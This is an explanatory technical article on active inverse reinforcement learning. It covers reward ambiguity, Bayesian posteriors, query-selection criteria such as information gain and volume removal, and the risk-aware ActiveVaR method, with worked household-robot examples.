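# Risk-Aware Questions for Resolving Reward Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

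## Why do demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour. The reward function scores states or actions by how much the person values them. Engineers use IRL for tasks that people can perform but find hard to specify, such as driving. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of the underlying cost function. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998.

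A handful of demonstrations usually fits several reward functions, and the best next action can depend on which one is correct. In active IRL, the learner narrows them down with queries, which are questions to the demonstrator, the person who supplies the behaviour. It ranks possible queries by a score called the selection criterion. Some criteria give the highest score to the query whose answer should reveal the most about the reward, while risk-aware criteria give higher scores to queries about situations in which the learner's way of acting could turn out badly.

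### States, values and regret

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP):

$$M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma, d_0)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. In the standard form of IRL the learner knows everything in this list except the reward function, which in its simplest form gives each state a number:

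$$R : S \to \mathbb{R}$$

Some papers score actions or whole transitions instead. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and it may be random:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \text{probability of action } a \text{ in state } s$$

The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average from a given state onwards:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

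An optimal policy has the highest possible value, $V_R^*(s)$. Regret is the value lost by following some other policy:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, s, R) = V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the policy is optimal from that state. Because regret depends on $R$, a learner cannot compute its own regret without the true reward. It can only compute the regret under each remaining candidate reward, and a risk-aware learner uses the spread of those values.

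### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even if the demonstrator never errs and the learner knows the chosen action in every state, the learner can't identify the reward from this information alone. A function that gives every state the same score makes every policy optimal, so it fits this demonstrator and any other. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). As a heuristic, they suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. In the setting of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), a solver may still return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. To avoid this, the paper's method adds constraints and, much like the earlier heuristic, searches for the reward under which the demonstrators outscore a much worse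 baseline policy by the widest gap.

Less trivial rewards fit too. Multiply every reward by ten and every policy's value grows tenfold, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Potential shaping is subtler. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The demonstrator now gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over an endless path, the discounted extra terms cancel in pairs, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so the best policy is the same under $R'$ as under $R$.

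Cao and colleagues calculated how much of the reward remains undetermined when the demonstrator takes every action with some positive probability and takes better actions more often. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward for each state and action has $nk$ unknowns. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so even perfect knowledge of the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, leaving $n$ unknowns free. On an 8 × 8 grid with four moves, 64 of the 256 unknowns are free. These free unknowns correspond to the values of the states, so an observer who knows only the policy cannot separate what the demonstrator gains now from what the demonstrator expects to gain later.

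*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same closed-form expression for all consistent rewards and tries to narrow the set with prior assumptions about sparsity and rank. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces. In a fixed environment, demonstrations still cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping or on events that never occur under the demonstrator's policy.

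### When the ambiguity does harm

Much of this ambiguity does not matter if the learner only needs to act well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare the ambiguity of a data source with the ambiguity that its intended use can tolerate. They prove that if the learner knows all the optimal actions in every state, the rewards consistent with that knowledge are exactly those with the same optimal actions. The learner can then compute an optimal policy from any of these rewards without asking the demonstrator anything.

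The proof assumes unlimited data and an unchanged environment, but a robot in a kitchen has neither. An expert who always acts well visits few states, and for the states the expert avoids, the demonstrations rule out only rewards high enough to make entering them the better choice. A change of environment can be a worse problem. Skalse and colleagues show that if the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any expected value for every action whose consequences have changed.

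Demonstrations under varied conditions can reduce this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, can determine that reward up to an added constant. A learner that chooses its own queries can seek out such variety.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives a household example. A person places a vase in the centre of a table, once. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or near the cup, which happened to be in the middle. The demonstration fits all three readings, and a robot can act on any of them without harm until somebody moves the cup.

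### Weighing the candidates

Instead of picking one reward by a rule, the learner can keep all the candidates and attach a probability to each. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this in 2007, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner starts from a prior $P(R)$, its beliefs before any evidence, and applies Bayes' rule to the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R)$$

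The result is the posterior. To compute it, the learner needs $P(D \mid R)$, the probability that a person with reward $R$ would have behaved in this way, and for that it needs a model of the person. The common choice is the noisily rational demonstrator, who takes better actions exponentially more often:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_R^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b \in A} \exp(\beta\, Q_R^*(s,b))}$$

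$Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. Choices are random at $\beta = 0$ and become closer to optimal as $\beta$ grows. The model treats separate choices as independent given the reward, so the learner multiplies their probabilities. Most methods assume $\beta$ is known, and errors in this model of the person can invalidate the safety guarantees built on it.

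In the vase example, suppose "centre" and "near the cup" each have a prior probability of one half, and $\beta = 1$. In the original layout, the cup stands in the middle of the table, and the person can put the vase either there or at the edge. Under both hypotheses, the middle is worth 2 and the edge 0. The probability of choosing the middle is therefore $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ under either one, so the posterior stays at 50/50 however many demonstrations the person gives in this layout.

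Now move the cup to a corner and ask again. Under "centre" the middle is worth 2 and the corner 0; under "near the cup" the numbers swap. The person chooses the middle, which has probability 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second:

$$P(\text{centre} \mid D) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 0.88$$

This answer lowers the chance of a regret of 2 from 50% to 12% for a learner that puts the vase in the middle of the new layout. A second answer of the same kind would raise the posterior to about 0.98. If the person were less reliable, with $\beta = 0.5$, the first answer would have raised it only to 0.73.

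Suppose "anywhere on the table" is added as a third hypothesis and each hypothesis has a prior of one third. Someone who does not care about position picks the middle half the time, so the original demonstration lowers "anywhere" to about 0.22 and leaves the other two at 0.39 each. The answer in the new layout moves "centre" to 0.69 and "near the cup" to 0.09, while "anywhere" stays at 0.22. A query can therefore separate two hypotheses very well without changing the probability of a third. Here that may not matter, since a person who is happy with any position loses nothing if the robot uses the centre.

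A noisy demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Perfect choices show only which option is best, while the frequency of mistakes shows how much better it is. Skalse and colleagues find that the full policy of a noisily rational person with known $\beta$ determines even the scale of the reward, which a perfect policy leaves ambiguous. This requires knowing $\beta$, because doubling the reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling $\beta$. It also requires people to make mistakes exactly as the formula describes, which seems like a strong assumption.

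Real problems have a continuum of candidate rewards, too many to list with their probabilities, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples instead. Their algorithm walks at random through the space of reward functions, moving to a neighbouring candidate with a probability that depends on how well that candidate explains the evidence. Over time, it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. They also show that Ng and Russell's 2000 method, given a perfect and fully known policy, amounts to reporting the most probable reward under one particular prior. A learner that keeps only that reward loses the probabilities of the others, which it needs to estimate its risk.

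### What the learner can ask

Work on active IRL uses several kinds of query. For the vase they might look like this:

- An action query presents one state and asks for the right action. "The cup is in the corner. Where does the vase go?"
- A demonstration query sets a starting state and asks for a whole run of behaviour. "Here is a bare table and a full tray. Please set the table."
- A critique query has the learner act out its own policy and asks the person to mark the good and bad stretches. The person might approve of where the vase ended up and object to the robot swinging it over the plates on the way.
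- A comparison query shows two courses of behaviour and asks which is better. "Vase in the centre, or vase beside the cup?"
- A bound query asks about a reward directly. "On a scale from 0 to 10, is a centred vase worth at least 5?"

The model of noisy choice covers more than demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, with a rule that translates every option into robot behaviour. In a comparison, the set has two options, and the learner knows both. A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done, so it can exclude more rewards than a comparison, but the learner has to guess what the options were and may guess wrong. The model also covers feedback that nobody requested, such as a shove or a press of the off switch. A bound query works more directly, because a "yes"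 that the learner trusts completely removes every reward below the bound.

The best query format depends on the task. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) argue that a driver will find it more natural to drive in a simulator for a while than to label unrelated snapshots. They expect comparisons to provide less information per query in general, but see a use for them when people cannot demonstrate the task well.

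### Whose risk?

Risk-sensitive IRL has a confusingly similar name and studies something else, the person's own attitude to risk. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, another holds 50 of each, and a red ball pays $100. Most people draw from the second urn. They still do so when black pays instead, which no single estimate of the unknown ratio can explain. The model in this literature is a person who considers a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions, the risk envelope, and judges an uncertain cost $Z$ by the worst of them:

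$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

The learner must find $\mathcal{P}$. In the simplest version studied by Chen and colleagues, the learner already knows the cost function. Its "queries" are disturbances, such as a lead car braking or accelerating, chosen to provoke reactions unlike those it has already seen. On six randomly generated systems with simulated experts, this made learning faster and less erratic. The evidence from human drivers is weaker, because the team analysed a continuous simulator session after the fact and did not test the active and passive versions against each other.

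In risk-aware active IRL, the reward is unknown, and the model of the person includes no special attitude to risk. "Risk" here means the learner's risk of acting on the wrong reward and incurring a large regret. But a person's reward and their attitude to risk can both explain the same behavior. For example, a driver who keeps a long gap may dislike being close to the car in front, or may fear that it will brake.

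## How does a learner choose the question that tells it most about the reward?

Before asking a query, a learner with a posterior over rewards can compute how each possible answer would change that posterior. It uses its model of the demonstrator to assign each answer a probability. The selection criterion combines these predictions into a score for the query. After each answer, the learner updates the posterior and scores the queries again.

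### Expected information gain

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. For a quantity $X$ with possible values $x$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a query $q$ is the average fall in the entropy of the reward once the answer $y$ arrives:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(R \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(R \mid D, q, y)\right]$$

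Entropy is an average of logarithms, so this difference is the average of a log ratio. By Bayes' rule, the ratio stays the same when the reward and the answer trade places:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{R,y}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(R \mid D,q,y)}{P(R \mid D)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{R,y}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid q,R)}{P(y \mid q,D)}\right]$$

Splitting the last logarithm gives a second form of the same quantity:

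$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q, D) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[H(y \mid q, R)\right]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward, which comes from the noise in the demonstrator's choices. A good query therefore has an answer the learner can't predict now but could if it knew the reward.

In the vase example, "centre" and "near the cup" are equally likely, so the reward starts with an entropy of 1 bit. The person picks the better spot 88% of the time. If the cup stands in the corner, either answer moves the posterior to 88/12, which has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the query provides about 0.47 bits of information. The second form gives the same result, because the two answers are equally likely (1 bit of entropy) and 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain if the learner knew the reward.

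| Query | Uncertainty of the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the middle: where does the vase go? | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Cup in the corner: where does the vase go? | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Which of two spots is better, when both rewards rate them equal? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer in the last row is as unpredictable as a yes-or-no answer can be, but it gives the learner no information about the reward. Noise also lowers the information gain. With $\beta = 0.5$, the corner query would provide only 0.16 bits.

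The second form is usually easier to compute when there are many candidate rewards, because a reward may have hundreds of unknowns while a comparison has only two possible answers. The learner samples rewards from the posterior, finds the answer each one predicts, and averages these predictions. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes this as searching for the query whose answer the remaining hypotheses disagree about most.

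A learner that chooses one query at a time ignores the queries that will follow. Finding the best whole sequence is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large problems. Choosing one at a time still has a guarantee, because information has diminishing returns. Asking the corner query a second time, for instance, would bring 0.21 bits, down from 0.47 the first time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (*Asking Easy Questions*, 2019) use this property to show that such a learner gathers a share $1-\epsilon$ of the information in the best sequence by asking $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions. For 95% of the information, that is about three times as many. The proof assumes a finite list of possible queries and no sampling error.

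### Unpredictable answers that carry no information

Several criteria use only the first term of the second form, or something close to it. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed one in 2023 for demonstration queries. For each possible starting state, the learner predicts the demonstrator's path and sums the entropy of the predicted action at each state along it.

Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld in which this "action entropy" fails. One corner is a jail that nobody can leave. Every action there has the same effect, so a noisily rational demonstrator picks one at random. With four actions, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum possible, and it would still be 2 bits if the learner knew the reward exactly. The rest of the grid has a known goal and three kinds of obstacle with unknown penalties. Across 16 random instances, the action-entropy learner kept asking for demonstrations from the jail and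 learned nothing useful. A learner that maximised expected information gain about the reward found an optimal policy within 10 queries every time.

The jail is an extreme case, but the problem also appears in ordinary grids. On random 8 × 8 grids, action entropy brought little further improvement after about 50 queries, because the learner kept asking about states where several actions were about equally good.

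Comparison queries have a similar problem. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose comparisons by a criterion called volume removal. They turned to comparisons because, as Sadigh and colleagues point out, people find it hard to demonstrate some behaviour, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and hard to put numbers on it. The reward in this line of work is a weighted sum of known features of a trajectory, such as speed or distance to other cars, and only the weights are unknown. After an answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability of that answer under those weights. If it doesn't rescale the result, the total falls below 1, and the missing part is the volume removed. On average over the answers, this comes to

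$$\text{VR}(q) = 1 - \sum_y P(y \mid q, D)^2$$

Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of queries needed for convergence. In simulated driving, their learner reached the right reward faster than learners that did not choose or construct their own queries.

But the formula depends only on how uncertain the learner is about the answer. For two options, its maximum is 0.5, and any query reaches it if the learner considers both answers equally likely. The corner query scores 0.5, and so does a choice between two identical placements of the vase. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query made of identical options is always a global maximum. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck at a local maximum before it reaches such a query.

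Even when the options differ, they can be too close for a person to judge. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and the person is equally likely to prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. To halve the range, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The second term of expected information gain lowers this question's score, because a person who barely notices the difference answers almost at random.

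In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four tasks: a simple linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. With 100 randomly drawn simulated users, information gain needed fewer questions on every task to bring the learned weights close to the true ones. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes when answering its questions, especially the early ones. Adding "about equal" as a third answer improved volume removal, because a question with two identical options no longer maximized its objective, but information gain still performed better.

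Human participants also favoured information gain, finding its questions easier than those from volume removal on all three tasks. Fifteen people worked with the driving and tossing simulations and twelve with the physical robot. Each answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method. On driving and tossing, participants also preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions, and they were more often unable to tell the options apart in the volume-removal questions. The samples were small. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same result, but with the same tasks and the same split of 30 questions, so it probably describes the same experiment and should not count as a replication.

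The advantage also depends on the model of the person. If the model is wrong about which choices people find hard, the learner will still ask hard questions. The reward need not be a weighted sum of features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) select comparisons in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* for rewards modelled by a Gaussian process, a flexible probability distribution over functions.

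### Uncertainty about the policy

The first criterion for active IRL measured uncertainty about the demonstrator's policy. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that a learner can be very unsure of the reward even when every reward it still considers possible implies the same behaviour in a given state. Asking the demonstrator for an action in that state would not help the learner tell those rewards apart.

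Each reward sampled from the posterior implies a probability for each action in a state. Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bins and let $\mu_{s,a}(k)$ be the share of sampled rewards whose probability for action $a$ falls in bin $k$. The score of a state is the entropy of these shares, averaged over actions:

$$\bar{H}(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_{s,a}(k)\log_2 \mu_{s,a}(k)$$

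The learner asks for the right action in the state with the highest score. It therefore avoids asking about the jail, where the score is zero because every reward implies the same random behaviour and all the samples land in one bin.

In one example of the method, the states were 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1, and the demonstrator always moved towards a peak at 0.15. After seeing the correct moves near both ends, the learner asked about positions 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak much as a bisection search would. Melo and Lopes later based an active method on generalised binary search (*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

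The benefit of choosing queries depended on the structure of the reward. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, the learner needed about a third as many demonstrated actions as with random queries. On a 10 × 10 grid where each state had its own unrelated reward, choosing queries had no visible advantage. Lopes and colleagues explain that when rewards are unrelated, an answer about one state reveals little about the best policy in the others. This may not be the whole explanation, because in 2025 Bajgar and colleagues found that information gain about the reward led to lower regret than the older entropy criteria on 8 × 8 grids that also had independent rewards.

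Bajgar and colleagues also object to policy entropy itself, with an example of two states and two actions in each. They set $\beta = 2$. In state $s_1$, the first action is worth 5 or 7 with equal probability and the second is worth 1, so the first is best either way. In state $s_0$, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the learner doesn't know which is better. They score a state by the entropy of the possible action probabilities:

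- In $s_1$, the demonstrator picks the first action with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994. These are two different values with equal probability, so the score is 1 bit.
- In $s_0$, the actions tie 82% of the time, which gives a probability of 0.5. Otherwise it is 0.88 or 0.12, each with a chance of 9%. The score is 0.860 bits.

The learner would therefore ask in $s_1$, where it already knows what to do.

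The original criterion handles this example correctly because it uses bins, which Bajgar and colleagues leave out. With any number of bins from 3 to 2,981, the values 0.9997 and 0.999994 fall into the same bin, so $s_1$ scores 0. State $s_0$ still scores 0.860, so the learner asks there. But the problem returns with less extreme numbers. If the first action in $s_1$ is better by either 1 or 1.5, the demonstrator picks it with probability 0.88 or 0.95. With ten bins, these values fall into different bins, and $s_1$ scores 1 bit again.

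Expected information gain ranks the states correctly in both versions because it measures only what one answer would reveal. An action in $s_0$ gives about 0.085 bits of information about the reward. An action in $s_1$ gives about 0.00015 bits in the original version and 0.013 in the milder one, since both candidate rewards predict nearly the same choice. Information about the reward could still be irrelevant to the policy. For learners that only need to act well, Bajgar and colleagues propose measuring information about regret instead.

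### Choosing behaviour for a person to critique

Asking people for the right action in an isolated state can confuse them, because they may not know the robot's controls or how it reached that state. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) instead uses critique queries, in which a person marks where a good stretch of the robot's behavior ends and a bad one begins. Each mark labels many actions at once.

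To learn from these labels, the learner needs a probability for each. Cui and Niekum compute the probability of "good" with the noisily rational formula, and the probability of "bad" is one minus that.

For each action, the learner computes the posterior it would have after either label. It measures the distance from the current posterior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and weights each distance by the probability of the label:

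$$\text{Gain}(s,a) = \sum_{y \in \{\text{good},\, \text{bad}\}} P(y \mid D)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(R \mid D, y)\,\|\,P(R \mid D)\big)$$

This average equals the expected information gain. The weights matter because a label that would change the posterior a lot may be very unlikely. If the learner is 99% sure that an action is good, a "bad" label would change its beliefs drastically, but it will almost never receive one.

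Searching every trajectory is impractical because, with four actions, there are 65,536 ways to take eight steps. Many would also look senseless to a person, such as going back and forth between two cells. Cui and Niekum instead sample rewards from the posterior and take trajectories from the optimal policy for each, so that every candidate is directed at a consistent goal. They add up the gains along a trajectory, assuming that each earlier step received its expected label. Later steps count for less because their estimates depend on more such assumptions.

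A small example on a 5 × 5 grid, with single actions as queries, shows how the numbers develop:

| Query | Estimated information gain | Entropy of the posterior afterwards | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any query | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 4.28 | 231.58 | 32% |
| 2 | 4.26 | 159.88 | 28% |
| 3 | 4.96 | 151.70 | 24% |
| 4 | 5.29 | 150.42 | 0% |

The estimated gain rises over the last three queries, while the measured fall in entropy shrinks from about 72 to 1.3. The method computes its estimates from samples, and they seem to be a poor guide to how much the learner will learn. The last query hardly changes the entropy but removes all the remaining regret, so a learner can gain little information about the reward overall and still find the one fact it needed to improve its policy.

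Cui and Niekum compared critiques with the policy-entropy method of Lopes and colleagues and with randomly chosen trajectories, on 8 × 8 grids with 8 to 48 features. For each critique of up to eight steps, the policy-entropy learner received the correct action in up to eight states. It had lower regret than the critique learner after 4 rounds, but the two were close after 12. Critiques did better per unit of effort in the reported 48-feature comparison, because labeling eight steps took only two or three segments. This assumes that one cut takes as much effort as one demonstrated action, which may not be true for real people. The critic was simulated and followed the optimal policy for the true reward, and performance suffered when the team added wrong labels.

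The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Each action in each candidate trajectory requires two new rounds of sampling from the posterior, and every sampling step requires solving an MDP.

### Choosing the environment

Demonstrations in one fixed environment cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, whichever demonstrations the learner requests. Adding demonstrations from a second, sufficiently different environment can help distinguish them, so the learner also has to choose which environments to use.

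In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a finite set of dynamics (transition probabilities and starting states). A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The goal is to infer a reward whose optimal policy works well under all the dynamics in the set.

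The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each choice of dynamics $P$, a matrix $\mathcal{H}_P$ measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to small changes in the weights. In some directions, such as potential shaping or the reward of a state that nobody can reach, the response is zero. The matrix $\mathcal{H}_k$ adds up the information from the $k$ rounds so far, and the score of $P$ is

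$$g_k(P) = \left\| \mathcal{H}_k^{\dagger/2}\, \mathcal{H}_P\, \mathcal{H}_k^{\dagger/2} \right\|_2$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. Roughly, the score is high if $P$ reveals a lot in a direction about which the learner knows little. The matrices depend on the unknown reward, so the learner begins with a warm-up, cycling through all the dynamics until its estimate is good enough. After that it always picks the highest score.

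Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the regret in the worst of the available environments. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, it shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the set of dynamics can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related measure that also accounts for noise. The bound requires that the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and that $m$ is not too large. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner simply kept cycling, the guarantee would get worse as the set grew, since it would keep returning to environments with nothing new to show.

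For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term, which no number of demonstrations can reduce. This term covers the directions that none of the available dynamics reveal. If every maze in the set has the same sealed room, the learner can't find out what the room is worth, and it may do badly in a new maze where the door is open. So the theorem guarantees a reward that works wherever the relevant differences have already affected the demonstrator's behaviour, but not the exact reward. It also assumes that $\beta$ is known, and a wrong value adds an error that more data will not remove.

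In experiments with sets of ten random environments, choosing among them made no difference when all ten revealed the same things about the reward. It helped most when some were much more unusual than others. After 100 demonstrations from such a set, the worst regret over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.136 for the two-phase method and 0.196 for cycling through the environments. A version without the warm-up did better, at 0.126, so the warm-up that the proof relies on may be longer than necessary. An earlier method by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), which looks for environments where the current reward estimate would do worst, reached 0.165.

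On a set of 100 mazes, the version without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator moved at random in these mazes, which showed that the reachable squares were all worth the same, because a demonstrator who valued some of them more would have headed for those. Random movement in the jail gives no information about the reward, because the demonstrator would move that way under any reward.

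## How does a learner choose questions by the risk that its own policy is bad?

A learner may not need to learn everything it could about the reward to act well. It can instead ask about the situations in which its current policy might do badly. Brown and colleagues presented such a method in 2018, which they describe as the first based on the performance of the learned policy. They named it ActiveVaR, after value-at-risk (VaR), a measure of loss from finance.

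### Value-at-risk

The measure came into IRL through earlier work on judging a finished policy. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before the robot touches a patient, the staff would want to know how much worse its policy could be than the best one. Each reward in the posterior implies a regret for the policy, so the posterior also gives a probability distribution over regrets. VaR is a quantile of that distribution:

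$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

At $\alpha = 0.95$, the learner assigns a probability of at least 95% to its regret $Z$ being no higher than the VaR. A higher $\alpha$ makes the measure more cautious, and users commonly choose 0.9 or more.

Brown and Niekum also considered the regret under the worst possible reward. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$. The value of a policy then depends only on its feature counts $\mu$, the discounted number of times it meets each feature on average. If the demonstrator acts optimally and has feature counts $\mu^*$, the worst weights put everything on the one feature where the two sets of counts differ most:

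$$\max_{\|w\|_1 = 1} w^\top(\mu^* - \mu^\pi) = \max_j \left|\mu^*_j - \mu^\pi_j\right|$$

Suppose the demonstrator's car spends 6 discounted steps in the left lane and the learner's car spends 2. If no other feature differs by more, the worst case is a reward that depends only on the left lane, and the regret is 4. The rest of the demonstrator's driving may make this reward extremely unlikely, but the worst-case regret is still 4. VaR accounts for these probabilities and leaves out the worst 5% of cases.

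The condition $\|w\|_1 = 1$ means that the absolute values of the weights sum to one. Without such a constraint, regrets under different rewards would not be comparable, because rescaling a reward rescales the regret. Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem because its effect cancels when the learner subtracts one policy's value from another's.

Brown and Niekum calculate a single VaR for a policy, based on its average regret over the starting states. ActiveVaR calculates a VaR for each state and next queries the state with the highest one.

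### One round of ActiveVaR

The learner begins with some demonstrations and a choice of $\alpha$. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a set of reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ from the posterior, using the random walk of Ramachandran and Amir.
2. Take the most probable reward found so far and compute the best policy for it, the MAP policy $\pi_{\text{MAP}}$.
3. For every state $s$ and every sampled reward $R_i$, compute the regret of the MAP policy:

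$$Z_i(s) = V^*_{R_i}(s) - V^{\pi_{\text{MAP}}}_{R_i}(s)$$

4. For each state, sort the $N$ regrets and take the $\alpha$-quantile, $\text{VaR}_\alpha(s)$.
5. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in the state where this value is highest.
6. Add the answer to the demonstrations and return to step 1.

The learner stops when the highest VaR of any state falls below the threshold $\epsilon$. If there are too many states to check, or infinitely many, it checks a random sample.

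Step 3 measures how much the learner would lose by following its current policy if $R_i$ were the true reward. The first term is the reward that the best policy for $R_i$ would collect, which the learner already knows from the sampling. The second term also takes little compute when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the learner can calculate once how often the MAP policy encounters each feature from each state, then reuse those counts for every sampled reward.

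For a worked example, suppose a robot carries trays around a house and has drawn 20 rewards. Starting from a doorway, its policy has these regrets, in ascending order:

$$0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,1,\,2,\,3,\,4,\,7,\,9$$

Since 95% of 20 is 19, the 0.95-VaR of the doorway is the 19th value, 7. Two other starting states have different patterns of regret:

| Starting state | Regrets under the 20 sampled rewards | Average regret | 0.95-VaR |
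|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | as listed above | 1.4 | 7 |
| Corridor | one 0, nine 2s, ten 3s | 2.4 | 3 |
| Staircase | nineteen 0s, one 60 | 3 | 0 |

ActiveVaR asks about the doorway. The robot loses more on average in the corridor, but it never loses much there. (Each state has at least one regret of zero because the MAP policy is the best policy for one of the sampled rewards.)

VaR misses the risk at the staircase. One reward in twenty would make the robot's behaviour there disastrous, and the average regret is the highest of the three, yet the VaR, which is the 19th value, is 0. VaR marks where the worst 5% of cases begins but doesn't measure how bad they are. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over those cases, would be 60 for the staircase and 9 for the doorway, so a learner using CVaR would ask about the staircase.

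Twenty samples also give only a rough estimate of the quantile. To get a bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence, Brown and Niekum draw more samples and take a value somewhat further up the sorted list.

### How the risk changes with the answers

In the vase example, "centre" and "near the cup" are equally likely, and the learner's current policy is to put the vase in the middle of the table. In the original layout, with the cup in the middle, this policy is right under both hypotheses, so the 0.95-VaR is 0 and the learner has no reason to ask. With the cup in the corner, the policy has a 50% chance of a regret of 2. The 0.95-VaR is therefore 2, so the learner asks where the vase goes.

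| Answers so far, all "in the middle" | Probability of "near the cup" | Average regret | 0.95-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.24 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.04 | 0 |

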